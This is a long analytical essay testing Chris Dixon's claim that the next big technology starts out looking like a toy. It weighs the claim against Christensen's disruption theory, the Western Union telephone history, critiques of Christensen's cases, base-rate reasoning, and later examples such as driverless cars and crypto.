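# "The next big thing will start out looking like a toy": Chris Dixon's claim about underrated technology

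## What did Dixon claim, and how does it rest on Christensen's theory?

Chris Dixon made the claim that "the next big thing will start out looking like a toy" in a short blog essay in early January 2010. He had co-founded Hunch, an internet startup, and Founder Collective, a fund that invests in young companies, and later became a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Dixon argued that established companies miss important new technologies because these are so weak at first that the companies they threaten see no reason to respond. His argument draws on the theory of disruptive innovation, which Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School developed in the 1990s.

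In *The next big thing will start out looking like a toy* (2010), Dixon asked why the list of top internet companies had changed so much in ten years. He ruled out complacency, because most of the companies that fell had frantically bought and built products to keep their places. His explanation was that "the next big thing always starts out being dismissed as a 'toy'", as worded in *When Toys Disrupt*, Mediaite's reprint of the whole essay. His examples were the telephone, the personal computer and the internet calling service Skype, and he expected similar technologies to fill the top lists of 2020. He presented this argument as one of Christensen's main insights. Most of it is, but Christensen's theory is much narrower than the claim that the next big thing "always" starts this way.

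### Christensen's theory

Christensen also started by asking why leading companies fail. For *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), he compiled the specifications of every disk drive introduced worldwide between 1975 and 1994 to find out why the industry's best firms kept going under. The data refuted his first guess, that the technology had moved too fast for them. The incumbents (companies already established in a market when a newcomer arrives) led every innovation that gave their existing customers more of what they wanted, including new recording heads that cost IBM and its rivals more than $100 million each to develop.

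A series of smaller drives ruined the incumbents, although these drives were worse by the standards of the incumbents' customers. In 1981 a typical 5.25-inch drive held 10 megabytes, while the 8-inch drive that minicomputer makers used held 60. The 5.25-inch drive also took five times as long to reach a piece of data and cost four times as much per megabyte. But it was much smaller, weighed less than a third as much and sold for $2,000 instead of $3,000. These features suited desktop computers, which hardly anyone owned yet.

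Christensen calls the first kind of change sustaining innovation, which improves a product in ways its existing customers already value. A disruptive innovation starts among customers whom incumbents neglect, improves, and then takes the main market. Christensen, Raynor and McDonald (2015), in *What Is Disruptive Innovation?*, distinguish two places where it can start. The first is a low-end foothold. Incumbents pursuing their most profitable customers tend to give the rest more performance than they can use, and some of those customers will happily buy something worse and cheaper. Discount shops and small steel mills began this way. The second is a new-market foothold, among people who had not been buying such a product. Xerox sold expensive photocopiers to large corporations, while school librarians and the organisers of bowling leagues made do with carbon paper. In the late 1970s other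 firms sold those people personal copiers, and then gradually entered Xerox's main market.

Christensen meant this strictly enough that the same article ruled out Uber. The company had reached hundreds of cities and a value of around $50 billion, and journalists routinely called it disruptive. But it began in San Francisco, which had plenty of taxis, and its customers were mostly people who already hired rides, so it had no new-market foothold. It had no low-end foothold either, since that would have required taxi firms to overshoot customers' needs by making cabs "too plentiful, too easy to use, and too clean". Few people thought Uber's service was worse than a taxi's. Christensen and colleagues therefore classed it as a sustaining innovation relative to taxis, though they thought it might well be disruptive relative to limousines. The journalist Steve Denning objected that taxi drivers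 certainly felt disrupted. In Denning's *Fresh Insights From Clayton Christensen On Disruptive Innovation* (2015), Christensen replied that this was true in the everyday sense of the word but not in the technical sense.

This definition does not require a product to look like a toy. The closest condition is that most of an incumbent's customers at first consider the product inferior. The Christensen Institute, which promotes the theory, gives the example of Apple, which first sold its computers "as a toy for children", but many inferior products, such as a small steel mill, look nothing like toys.

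The Uber ruling also shows that Christensen's theory doesn't support Dixon's "always". The theory implies that disruptive innovations start out inferior, but not that every next big thing is a disruptive innovation. Christensen and colleagues explicitly reject that second claim: some newcomers succeed by other routes, and some take the disruptive route and fail, as most internet retailers of the late 1990s did. Christensen's evidence supports the weaker claim that the disruptive route gives newcomers better odds, since only 6% of the entrants that came into the disk-drive industry with sustaining innovations succeeded. Dixon similarly wrote that incumbents usually buy or copy startups with sustaining innovations.

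Dixon and Christensen also differ on why incumbents fail. Dixon thinks they don't foresee how fast a weak product will improve, while Christensen thinks they often have that foresight. Seagate, a leading maker of 5.25-inch drives, had working 3.5-inch prototypes by early 1985 and showed them to its customers, who made desktop computers. The customers wanted 40 or 60 megabytes, and the prototype held 20 at a higher cost, so Seagate's executives cancelled the project. Christensen thinks the executives read their own market very accurately. By the time Seagate shipped a 3.5-inch drive, in 1988, the industry had sold nearly $750 million worth of them, at first largely for portable computers. Seagate could have delayed this long without anyone there thinking the drive was a toy, because the customers it relied on for revenue did not want it.

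### The arithmetic of catching up

Dixon and Christensen describe the same mechanism, which rests on the observation that technologies tend to improve faster than people's needs grow. A new product begins by undershooting, or performing worse than most users need. It survives by selling to buyers who need less, or who value something else about it, such as small size. It improves each year until it meets mainstream needs, and mainstream buyers then switch because it is still cheaper or more convenient. The product doesn't have to match the incumbent's, whose extra performance may by then be more than most people can use.

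How long this takes is a matter of compound growth. If a product improves by a fraction *g* each year and needs grow by a fraction *h*, then after *t* years performance has multiplied by (1 + *g*)^*t* and needs by (1 + *h*)^*t*. Setting the two levels equal and taking logarithms gives the crossing time:

t = ln(need / performance) / ln((1 + g) / (1 + h))

Dixon's essay contains no numbers, so these are only illustrative. Suppose a product delivers 10% of what users need, and those needs grow by 10% a year. A product that improves by 40% a year catches up in about 9.5 years, while one that improves by 15% a year takes about 52. One that improves no faster than needs grow never catches up. At launch, all three would be equally weak and equally easy to mock.

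Applied to real disk drives, the formula puts the crossing too late. Around 1980 the largest of the early 8-inch drives held 40 megabytes, while makers of mainframe computers wanted 300 to 400. Christensen puts the growth in the drives' capacity at more than 40% a year and the growth in mainframe needs at 15%. Starting from 40 and 300 megabytes, the formula gives a crossing after roughly ten years, in about 1990, but 8-inch drives were good enough for lower-end mainframes by the mid-1980s. The likeliest reason is that mainframes differed in how much capacity they needed. A cheaper mainframe that needed only about 107 megabytes in 1980 would, at the same growth rates, have been within the drives' reach by 1985. The smaller drives had also become cheaper per megabyte and less sensitive to vibration. The crossing therefore starts with the least demanding customers and works upwards, so an incumbent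 that watches only its best customers will notice it late.

The rates differ greatly between industries. The steelmaker Nucor, which ran small mills, needed more than 40 years to match the revenue of the largest traditional producers, while Compaq, which sold personal computers, caught up with the minicomputer leader DEC in 12. *Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) describes hotels as a case where the line has been almost flat, and cheap chains have struggled to move up and challenge hotels like the Four Seasons. Christensen told Denning that disruption doesn't occur where the line is flat. Budget hotels are inferior and cheap and have a low-end foothold, but for decades that did little to help them move upmarket.

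### Telling disruptive toys from mere toys

Dixon says in the essay that a product may look like a toy and never become the next big thing. An early response, the Techdirt blog post *The Next Big Innovation Will Start Out Looking Like A Toy* (4 January 2010), praised the essay for capturing how dismissive people can be, but added that concluding that all such "toys" will succeed "would be a logic failure".

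To separate the two kinds, Dixon proposed looking at "products as processes". A product gets better when its designers add features, but he considered this a relatively weak force. He thought forces outside the company were much stronger, such as chips getting cheaper, bandwidth spreading and phones getting smarter. A disruptive product is designed so that it improves as these changes happen. In effect, Dixon was asking for an improvement path, meaning an account of why and how fast a technology will get better. In terms of the formula, he was telling people to find *g* instead of focusing on today's performance.

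His fullest example is Wikipedia, where the outside force is the users. Dixon took the account from *Here Comes Everybody*, a book by the internet writer Clay Shirky. Vandals and cranks damage the encyclopedia every day, but other people repair and extend it slightly faster. Anyone who had judged Wikipedia as a finished product in 2001 would have seen a toy, but its design features turned many edits, including bad ones, into a net improvement. Dixon added that people's need for encyclopedic information stays fairly constant, so steady progress was bound to meet it eventually. If needs also stayed constant in the earlier illustration, the product that improves 15% a year would catch up in about 16 years instead of 52.

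This is a much better test than whether something looks like a toy, because other people can check the answer. But it is harder to apply in advance than the Wikipedia story suggests. By 2010 it was clear that repairs to Wikipedia had outpaced the damage, but an observer in 2001 would have had to guess. An outside force also has to address the product's actual weakness. Cheaper chips, for example, help a slow computer a lot but do very little for a budget hotel.

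The test leaves out how firms use a technology, which Christensen had come to regard as central. Dixon wrote of disruptive *technologies*, the term Christensen used in 1997. By 2006, according to course material from the Open University, Christensen found that term misleading. Christensen and colleagues explained in their 2018 history that no innovation is disruptive in itself, because firms choose how to use it. In the 1950s RCA put transistors into the markets where it already sold vacuum tubes, while Sony put them into pocket radios for teenagers who had not been customers before. Both firms had the same technology with the same improvement path, but only Sony's use of it was disruptive, and Sony later displaced incumbents like RCA in televisions.

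### Later versions of the claim

Dixon has restated the argument several times, and "always" had become "often" by 2017. The text accompanying that year's video for Andreessen Horowitz, Dixon's *Why the Next Big Thing Will Look Like a Toy*, uses the weaker wording and raises the question of how to tell a transformative technology from one that really is just a toy.

Dixon came closest to making the idea usable in a Twitter thread of 27 July 2021, which he republished as *A few common ways new technologies can be misunderstood*. He replaced three common complaints about new technologies with questions. "Looks like a toy" became "How fast will it improve?" "Too expensive" became a question about how fast the price will fall. His example was sequencing a human genome, which cost $100 million twenty years earlier and less than $1,000 by 2021, which works out at a fall of about 44% a year. "Doesn't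 solve a problem" became a question about whether the technology provides new capabilities.

That last question does not fit the catching-up model very well. Early owners of personal computers mostly wrote games and tinkered, and some of them went on to create the word processor and the spreadsheet. Dixon observed, borrowing the point from the computer scientist Sep Kamvar, that nobody in 1989 would have said their life lacked a network of linked hypertext. In such cases the product has no fixed level of need to reach, because its users discover the need as they go. Nobody can then calculate a crossing time beforehand, however well they know the rate of improvement.

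The 2024 book *Read Write Own* contains the most developed version of the claim. An extract, *The next big tech trend will start out looking like a toy*, repeats much of the 2010 essay almost word for word but replaces "always" with "often". Dixon now calls the outside forces "exponential forces", and his examples are network effects (a service gains value as more people join it), the feedback between a platform and its apps, and software that other developers can reuse and build on. He also now says that products that improve only bit by bit are not disruptive.

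The extract also adds a second condition, missing from the 2010 essay, that a disruptive product must conflict with the incumbents' business models. Apple is sure to be working on phones with better batteries and cameras, so a startup would be foolish to compete on those. A product that made phones less valuable would be more promising, because Apple has little reason to build it. This condition brings Dixon much closer to Christensen, who had always explained disruption mainly by the incumbent's customers and profits. It also lets a forecaster check who would lose money if the toy worked.

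Dixon applied the argument to blockchains, in which his firm invests, and contrasted them with artificial intelligence, which he treated as a trend whose importance few people doubt. He ended by saying that incumbents "by definition" overlook disruptive innovations. Taken literally, that would make part of his claim true by definition, since any technology that incumbents noticed in time would not count as disruptive. It would also exclude one of Christensen's own cases, the 3.5-inch drive, which Seagate, an incumbent, had built and shown to its customers.

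## Does the history behind the claim hold up?

Dixon's 2010 essay, 2021 thread and 2024 book all use the same lead example: in the 1870s Western Union, the dominant American telegraph company, turned down a chance to buy the telephone. The first telephones carried a voice only a mile or two. In the version that Mediaite reprinted, Western Union didn't see how its main customers, businesses and railroads, would use them, and failed to anticipate how fast they would improve. Parts of this account are true, but Western Union did not overlook the telephone.

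### Western Union and the telephone

In the popular version of the story, told in American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight*, Alexander Graham Bell and his associates offered Western Union all of Bell's telephone patents for $100,000 late in 1876. William Orton, Western Union's president, supposedly asked what the company could do with "an electrical toy". The article calls his refusal the worst decision in American business history.

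The toy remark is the best-documented part. Hochfelder (2002), in *Constructing an Industrial Divide*, traces it to a book on the telephone that George Prescott published in 1884. Chauncey Depew, a railroad lawyer, also recalled it in a 1924 memoir. Late in 1876 Gardiner Hubbard, Bell's chief backer and future father-in-law, offered Depew a sixth of the invention for $10,000, and Depew asked Orton for advice. In the passage that Wondermark's *True Stuff* quotes, Orton said there was nothing in the scheme "except as a toy". He added that if the device had any value, Western Union owned an earlier patent of Elisha Gray's that made Bell's worthless. The details are unreliable, because Depew was writing almost fifty years later and, by Wondermark's chronology, Western Union didn't buy Gray's patent until 1877. But Orton probably did call the telephone a toy, since two accounts published forty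 years apart attribute the word to him.

The evidence for the $100,000 offer is weaker. Wondermark found only one source for the figure, a recollection by Bell's assistant Thomas Watson. Watson first told the story in 1913, at a meeting of telephone veterans, and AT&T, the company that grew out of Bell's, later put it in a publicity booklet. Hochfelder found no mention of any such negotiations before February 1878 in the letterbooks of Orton and his successor, Norvin Green. But Hubbard's letters suggest that the two sides talked from October 1876 to December 1877, so he probably did make some kind of offer. The letters point to a long negotiation, though, rather than a single scornful refusal.

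The most quoted document is almost certainly a fake. This supposed internal Western Union memo calls the plan for a telephone in every city "idiotic on the face of it" and the device "hardly more than a toy". Wondermark, building on research by Phil Lapsley, found no trace of it in print before 1968, when Richard Levine published it in an engineering journal after combining two versions that had circulated among engineers. Depew, whom people often describe as the memo's recipient and Western Union's president, joined the company's board only in 1881 and never ran it.

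Western Union's actions are much better documented. In March 1875, a year before Bell first transmitted speech, Orton invited Bell to bring the apparatus to New York and work on it with the company's electricians, but offered no money. After Bell patented the telephone, Western Union bought rival patents from Gray and Amos Dolbear, hired Thomas Edison to design a better instrument, and put Edison's telephones into production. Bell sued for patent infringement in 1878. By Hochfelder's account, Western Union spent about $1 million on telegraph and telephone patents during Orton's presidency (1866 to 1878). Attempts at an agreement with Bell failed in 1878 and again in the spring of 1879, and that July Green was still demanding the larger share of a joint company, or at least an equal one. The two sides settled later in 1879, with Bell taking the telephone and Western Union keeping the telegraph.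 By then Western Union also faced a threat from the financier Jay Gould, who was building a rival telegraph company whose managers were in touch with Bell's.

Orton may well have underrated the telephone in 1876, for roughly the reason Dixon gives. Most of Western Union's daily business was short commercial messages, such as stock trades. One telegraph line could carry up to four of these at once, while a telephone call took up a whole line and didn't reach far. Other experts had similar doubts. Gray wrote in 1875 that the talking telegraph had "no commercial value at present", and the British Post Office turned down Bell's English patent. Even Hubbard wrote in January 1878 that he doubted anyone could make a valuable instrument under the 1876 patents. He thought the useful features were in the 1877 patents.

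But Western Union's misjudgment lasted perhaps a year. By the time it gave up the telephone in 1879, it had been making telephones itself and knew what they could do. Orton's remark to Depew is also poor evidence of what Orton believed, since he was talking an investor out of funding a competitor. Depew recalled that Orton came to the house that night to warn again that Western Union would take the telephone away from Bell. Orton is unlikely to have made the trip if he thought the device worthless. Wondermark adds that Orton hated Hubbard, who had campaigned against Western Union in Congress, but Hochfelder found letters showing that the two were friendly and sometimes socialised, and the commercial motive is enough to explain the visit.

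Dixon's point about improvement holds up better. The 1879 contract did not keep Bell out of long-distance communication. By about 1940, a three-minute call between New York and San Francisco cost slightly less than a twenty-word telegram and a twenty-word reply. The telephone did catch up with the telegraph in its main business, but this took around sixty years, and Western Union's managers knew about the threat for nearly all of that time.

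### Christensen's other cases

Dixon referred readers to Christensen's books for more examples, and one weak example would matter little if those were sound. Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh checked them in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (2015), published in MIT Sloan Management Review. They questioned 79 industry experts about the 77 cases in *The Innovator's Dilemma* and its sequel, which Christensen wrote with Michael Raynor. King's *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation* (2017) reports that more than half of the experts were academics, and the rest were financial analysts, people from the industries and writers of industry histories. The interviewers didn't mention disruptive innovation until the end, to avoid steering the answers. When experts on the same case disagreed, King and Baatartogtokh counted the answer that favoured the theory.

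| Element of the theory | Cases that fit | Cases that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbents were improving their products | 53 | 24 |
| Incumbents overshot what most customers could use | 17 | 60 |
| Incumbents were able to respond | 47 | 30 |
| Incumbents floundered, losing significant market share | 48 | 29 |
| All four elements | 7 | 70 |

Amazon, Salesforce and the accounting program QuickBooks fitted the theory well, but most cases did not. Computer animation replaced hand drawing because hand drawing cost too much, not because it had become better than audiences wanted. When the interviewers asked a doctor about surgery before endoscopy, the doctor replied, "What would such overshoot look like: too little risk of death?" Christensen and Raynor implied that post offices could have defended themselves by offering email, but an expert pointed out that post office executives had very little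 control over labour practices or prices. Catalogue sales developed alongside department stores without displacing them.

According to Tuck School of Business' *Deflating Disruption Theory*, earlier statistical tests, including two that King published with Chris Tucci, had also failed to support the theory. Christensen had replied that such tests used blunt measures and that careful study of individual cases showed the theory's power. King and Baatartogtokh therefore went through his cases one by one.

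In Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption*, the economist Joshua Gans made a different complaint, that they read the theory too literally. He argued that the theory concerns well-managed firms, so the 24 cases where incumbents weren't improving should be excluded. He called overshoot a "side-show", because a firm can give its customers exactly what they want and still get into trouble. He also wanted a stricter test of failure than floundering. Gans didn't run this new test, but the totals in the table limit the possible results. If incumbents were improving in 53 cases and floundered in 48, they did both in at least 24 cases and at most 48. The theory would therefore hold in between 45% and 91% of Gans's 53 cases, and in fewer with a stricter definition of failure. That is a far better result for Christensen's theory than 7 out of 77. Even so, Gans accepted that the cases as a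 whole don't fully support the theory.

Baatartogtokh replied under the post that overshoot can't be left out, because it creates the opening for a cheaper newcomer. He also pointed out that Christensen and Raynor had picked the 77 cases themselves, which should have made them unusually favourable to the theory. The magazine then printed responses by Juan Pablo Vázquez Sampere, Bienenstock and Zuckerman in *Debating Disruptive Innovation*. Vázquez Sampere objected that the theory has more than four elements and that 79 experts are too few for 77 industries. The second objection has some force, since with so few experts per case any single verdict could easily be wrong. But at least 22 verdicts would have to be wrong in the same direction to turn 17 cases of overshoot into a majority.

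### What this means for Dixon's argument

The overshoot result weakens Dixon's claim less than it weakens Christensen's. Dixon's claim requires newcomers to improve faster than people's needs grow, which can happen even if no incumbent has yet satisfied those needs. But newcomers then face a harder task, because customers still have a use for the incumbent's extra performance.

A more serious problem for Dixon is that needs often rise with performance. On office computer networks, for example, data rates increased rapidly and customers kept finding ways to use the extra bandwidth. So the growth of needs, *h* in the catching-up formula, depends partly on how fast incumbents improve. In the earlier illustration, the product that improved by 40% a year caught up in about 9.5 years. If the incumbents' progress pulled needs up by 30% a year instead of 10%, the same product would take about 31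 years.

King and Baatartogtokh describe similar failures in two of Christensen's forecasts. In 1995 Christensen and Joseph Bower warned that disk-drive companies were ignoring the new 1.8-inch drives in an "eerily familiar" way. Gary Marks, an executive at the drive maker Conner Peripherals, disagreed publicly, and they answered that he was making "exactly the mistake we warn against". By 2015 the larger 2.5-inch and 3.5-inch drives dominated the industry, and nobody made 1.8-inch drives any more. In 2003 Christensen and Raynor predicted that ultrasound would disrupt X-rays and other radiation imaging. Instead, X-ray tomography and then magnetic resonance imaging improved so much that ultrasound remained a specialised tool, used for example in prenatal care. The disk-drive failure is more worrying because Christensen had built the theory on that industry.

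Christensen also made the opposite mistake when he used the theory to play down the iPhone's prospects in 2007. King recounts that Christensen later called the iPhone disruptive after all, but to personal computers rather than to other phones. A theory that can be made to fit either outcome after the fact gives forecasters little help.

The survey had no question about whether incumbents had dismissed the newcomer, so it can't settle the part of Dixon's claim about toys. The interviews did turn up real dismissals. Upmarket bookshops at first discounted the threat from mall chains, and the big meatpackers did the same with boxed beef. But experts also described incumbents who had good reasons not to respond. To copy the low-cost carriers, an established airline would have needed different planes and new workers, airports and gates. An expert on disk drives agreed that Seagate had been slow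 with the 3.5-inch drive, but said that Seagate and its rivals usually responded effectively to such threats. Christensen himself co-wrote a teaching case about a startup that planned a camera as thin as a credit card and hoped the big companies would ignore it. An established competitor noticed, brought out a better product, and drove the startup out of the market.

King and Baatartogtokh also offer a rival explanation for the turnover among top internet companies, which prompted Dixon's essay. They think incumbents were outnumbered in at least 30% of the cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten incumbents place five bets each, with a 5% chance of success per bet, while 1,000 startups place one bet each, with a 1% chance. The incumbents are five times as good at choosing, but they can expect 2.5 winners, against ten for the startups. Four-fifths of the new leaders would then be startups,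 even if no incumbent had dismissed anything as a toy.

### The forecast for 2020

Dixon's essay contains one forecast with a date. He wrote that the new names on the top internet lists of 2020 would be disruptive technologies, "the ones that sneak by because people dismiss them as toys". He didn't say whose lists he meant or what would count as dismissal.

Rankings from the measurement firm Comscore don't allow a fair comparison, though they are the natural source because the firm ranked American web properties by monthly visitors throughout the period. Comscore withheld its top 50 until May 2010 while it changed its method, so it published no ranking for the month of the essay (Comscore, 2010). Its December 2010 ranking can serve as a baseline (comScore, 2011). But the June 2020 ranking mentioned in IP CloseUp's *20 years of Internet Bigs* (2020) combined desktop and mobile use, so it measures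 something different from the 2010 ranking and favors services that people use mainly on phones. Comscore's rankings from 2017 to 2019 can still give a rough idea of who the newcomers were.

No newcomers had reached the very top by April 2017. The five largest internet properties that month were Google, Facebook, Yahoo, Amazon and Microsoft (comScore, 2017), and all five had been in the top seven in December 2010. Facebook can't count as a success for the forecast, because it was already in the top ten a year before Dixon wrote (Comscore, 2009). Dixon's essay began by noting how much the list had changed over the previous decade, but the leaders changed much less in the next one.

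Further down, comScore's ranking for May 2017 includes several names that were missing from the top 50 in December 2010, among them Twitter, Snapchat, Pinterest, Yelp, Spotify and CafeMedia. Twitter probably fits Dixon's claim best. The technology journalist Mathew Ingram later admitted that he saw no potential in it for at least a year after its launch. But this is a recollection, and Ingram brought up Dixon's essay while making it. Twitter also launched in 2006, so by 2010 Dixon didn't need much foresight to expect it on later lists. Checking the others properly would require reviews and press reports from each service's first years. Without those, it would be a mistake to count Snapchat or Pinterest as support for the claim just because they seem like the right type.

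Visual Capitalist's *The 20 Internet Giants That Rule the Web* lists CafeMedia and Mediavine among the later top 20, but they clearly don't fit the claim. Both companies manage advertising for other people's websites, a business that would be hard to mistake for a toy. Mediavine announced that it had entered Comscore's top 25 (Mediavine, 2019). It ranked so high because of the combined audience of the nearly 5,700 independent publishers it represented.

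Dixon later gave TikTok as an example of a newcomer that caught the incumbents off guard. It did reach a top list at about the right time. In figures from the internet company Cloudflare, reported by CBS News (2021), it ranked no higher than seventh before 2021 and then first on most days from that August. But by Dixon's account, Instagram and Twitter both had video well before TikTok became popular and put their older products first, and Twitter closed its own short-video app, Vine, in 2017. This resembles Seagate shelving a drive it had already built more than it resembles a company overlooking a toy.

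If the forecast was about all the newcomers, the advertising managers probably disprove it. If Dixon meant only that some of them would have looked trivial at first, he was probably right, but that forecast is much easier to get right.

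## Does being called a toy make a technology more likely to succeed?

Dixon's examples are technologies that people once dismissed and that later became important, such as the telephone. A forecaster needs to know how likely a technology that people dismiss today is to succeed. The examples don't show this, because most successful technologies could have been called toys at first even if nearly everything people call a toy fails.

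Examples like Dixon's can't show whether being called a toy makes a technology more likely to succeed because of survivorship bias, the error of drawing a rule from successes alone when the failures have been forgotten. Writers still repeat Orton's remark about the telephone, but they have little reason to repeat a similar remark about a gadget that soon disappeared.

To correct for this, a forecaster needs the base rate and the likelihood ratio. The base rate is the share of all new technologies that become important. The likelihood ratio is how much more often successful technologies are called toys than failed ones are.

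### A worked example

Good figures are hard to find, so the ones here are invented. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 new technologies became important, a base rate of 1%, and that people called 8 of those 10 toys, along with 495 of the 990 that came to nothing. The likelihood ratio is 80% divided by 50%, or 1.6. Of the 503 technologies called toys, 8 became important, which is 1.6%.

So the label is some evidence of success in this example. A technology that nobody called a toy has only a 0.4% chance of succeeding (2 in 497). But a forecaster who hears the label should still expect failure about 98 times in 100. The result depends heavily on how often people call failures toys, which survivorship bias hides. If people had called 80% of the failures toys, the label would provide no evidence either way. At 90%, it would be slight evidence against success.

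A steep improvement path can make much more difference than the label. Suppose that 6 of the 8 successful toys had one, compared with 25 of the 495 failed toys. Then 31 technologies have both the label and a steep path, and 6 of them, or 19%, succeed. Most of the increase comes from the path, which has a likelihood ratio of about 15 among the toys. If steep paths occurred at the same rates among the successes and failures that nobody called toys, a forecaster who knew only about the path would put the chance of success at 13%.

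### Evans's demand for a theory

In his 2020 essay *Not even wrong*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans argues that neither calling something a toy nor replying that "people always say that" has any predictive value. Strictly, a label with no predictive value has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, and Evans gives no figures to show that this one does. But the practical advice would be much the same at 1.6, because a forecaster would still need a theory of why the technology will get better and why people will change their behaviour to use it.

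Evans compares two machines that looked like expensive toys. The Wright brothers' Flier could travel only about 200 metres, and the Bell Rocket Belt, a jet pack of the early 1960s, could stay up for only 21 seconds. Engineers could improve the Flier with bigger engines and better materials, and Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel six years later. The Rocket Belt burned almost a litre of fuel per second, so half an hour in the air would have taken nearly two tonnes, far more than anyone can carry. Evans adds that engineers knew this in 1962, so the judgment doesn't depend on hindsight.

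Other cases are less clear. In a longer version from 2017, Evans described the car phones of the late 1940s, which filled the boot of a car and allowed only dozens of simultaneous calls in a city. Making them small and common took the computer industry and the invention of cellular networks, so for about thirty years nobody could do this by improving the existing product. The inventor Hiram Maxim had a similar problem with flight in the late 19th century. He believed he had solved everything except the engine, because steam engines were too heavy for their power. Someone else's internal combustion engine then solved that problem.

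Such judgments can go wrong, as one of Evans's own did. In the 2017 essay, Evans argued that voice interfaces had no path to becoming a general way of using computers, because they would need general AI, which was "(at best) a few decades away". Chatbots that could attempt an answer to almost any question arrived about five years later. The Rocket Belt verdict was much safer because it rested on a physical limit that anyone could calculate. With voice interfaces, Evans knew only that nobody had a method yet, which is weaker evidence because somebody may find one.

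It is even harder to judge why people will change, and Evans admits that the answer is partly subjective. He suggests looking at the new capability instead of the proposed use. Edison expected people to use sound recording for sermons, and a critic who argued about the demand for sermons would have missed the value of recorded sound. In 2000, telecoms investors kept asking which application would justify faster mobile networks, and the answer turned out to be the internet in general. Evans's advice is useful, but it doesn't give a forecaster anything comparable to the fuel calculation.

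### Driverless cars

In 2020 Evans gave driverless cars as an example of a technology whose path to improvement might have run out. Machine learning had taken them from not working at all to working fairly well, but the last 10% looked as if it might take 90% of the effort. Evans wondered whether the industry was now in Maxim's position, waiting for an invention whose timing nobody could predict.

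Six years later, the cars work well enough to sell rides to the public. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, gave 15 million rides in 2025 and operates in 15 American cities (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). In California alone, it completed 1.53 million driverless rides in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier, according to state regulator figures reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

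The last 10% has still been expensive. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026. In the third quarter, its remote staff stepped in about 4 times per 100 rides in California, and its cars drove nearly 48% of their miles there without a rider. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and other businesses lost $2.05 billion that quarter on revenue of $372 million. Investors are betting that this will change, and valued Waymo at $126 billion in February.

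Evans only said the path *might* have run out, so this doesn't refute him, but it does show that a path may be of little help in predicting timing. An observer in 2020 could see that the cars had improved enormously but had no good way to tell whether the remaining work would take three years or thirty. It's also unclear whether the product will pay for itself, and judging that would require a path for costs as well as one for engineering.

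### Crypto

Crypto is a harder test of Dixon's argument, because some of it succeeded and Dixon was investing in it. He applied the argument to blockchains, shared databases that no single company has to control, while running Andreessen Horowitz's crypto funds. Molly White, in *Narrative over numbers* (2023), counts four of these funds between 2018 and 2022, the first worth $350 million and the last $4.5 billion. A fifth fund brought the total to nearly $10 billion, according to The Information's *Andreessen Horowitz to Drop ‘Crypto’ From Name of Flagship Blockchain Fund*.

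Non-fungible tokens (NFTs), the most toy-like use of blockchains, did badly. They are blockchain records that mark who owns a particular item, often a digital picture. In January 2022 an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies forecast that the NFT market would be worth more than $80 billion by 2025. In August 2026 it was worth roughly $1.7 billion, according to Tomlin's *32 NFT predictions that aged like milk* (2026). The founder of Star Atlas, a game with NFT spaceships, had said it could bring in billions of users, but one of its released games had 2,000 a month when the company stopped tracking them. People do still trade NFTs. EconoTimes' *NFT Sales Rise to $35.11 Million as Transactions Decline* (2026) reports $35.11 million in sales for a single week in November.

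Many other crypto projects failed. PYMNTS's *More Than 100 Crypto Projects Have Folded in 2026* (2026) counted more than 100 closures, bankruptcies and disappearances by early August. Farcaster, a social network built on blockchains, had only about 250,000 monthly users, and its founders returned $180 million and sold it, according to *a16z“杀死”Crypto* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

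The clearest success is stablecoins, tokens that hold a fixed value, such as one dollar, because their issuers keep matching assets in reserve. People made $482 billion of payments with them in the first nine months of 2026, up 45% from a year earlier, according to Whale Alert's *Stablecoin payments rise 45% to $482 billion* (2026). Huxiu also counts stock-market bitcoin funds and blockchain versions of ordinary financial assets as successes, but notes that much of this depends on centralised companies or restricted blockchains.

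In June 2022, Dixon said that no disruptive technology other than blockchains had a chance of taking down the internet giants (Prater, 2022, *Is crypto crumbling, or is it merely in the 'incubation phase'?*). That was a more specific prediction than that blockchains would be useful. By March 2025, he thought the fight over social networks might already be over, and that blockchains were succeeding mostly in finance (Conversations with Tyler, 2025, *Chris Dixon on Blockchains, AI, and the Future of the Internet*). Stablecoins have spread partly through links with Visa and Mastercard, which makes them look more like a sustaining innovation for those incumbents than a threat to them.

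Evans's two questions explain this split fairly well. Blockchains had an improvement path. Dixon told the interviewer, Tyler Cowen, that they had reached a long-standing target of sending money in one second for one penny. That greatly helped importers with foreign invoices to pay, who already wanted fast, cheap transfers, but it didn't make people want a cartoon picture or a new social network. White gives a similar example from 2023. The blockchain Aptos had advertised a peak of 160,000 transactions per second before its launch, but it was handling around seven, probably because there was so little demand.

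### Can the argument fail?

Critics of crypto often heard that their scorn was a good sign. In Real Life's *Kids' Stuff* (2022), Richard Woodall called Dixon's idea "rhetorical ju-jitsu" because it seems to turn any criticism into a strength. If all scorn shows that a product is ahead of its time, no criticism can count as evidence against it.

Dixon in effect answers Woodall's objection by saying that some technologies start out flawed and stay that way. His test of products as processes was meant to identify them. The objection therefore applies to people who quote the slogan without using the test, but it doesn't refute the claim as Dixon stated it.

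In the worked example, mockery raises a technology's chances from 1% to 1.6%, so the absence of mockery has to lower them, to 0.4%. Anyone who counts scorn in a bad year as evidence for a technology should therefore have counted enthusiasm in a good year as evidence against it. There was plenty of enthusiasm for crypto when Dixon raised $4.5 billion for it. In *Read Write Own, Reviewed*, the political scientist Dave Karpf mocks him for calling blockchains a "non-consensus bet" in 2024, since they had arguably been a consensus bet two years earlier. Karpf thinks people had lost faith in blockchains because they knew the technology too well.

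Dixon's defences of crypto have also lacked a deadline. During the 2022 crash he said blockchains were in an "incubation phase", like the clunky mobile phones of the 1980s. In February 2026, in a16z crypto's *The long game for crypto*, he answered people who said the non-financial uses were dead by writing that this was the "financial era of blockchains" and that he had never expected every use to arrive at once. This may turn out to be right, as it did for mobile phones. But nobody can test the claim without a date or a result that would count as failure, and it would apply equally well to a technology that never succeeds.

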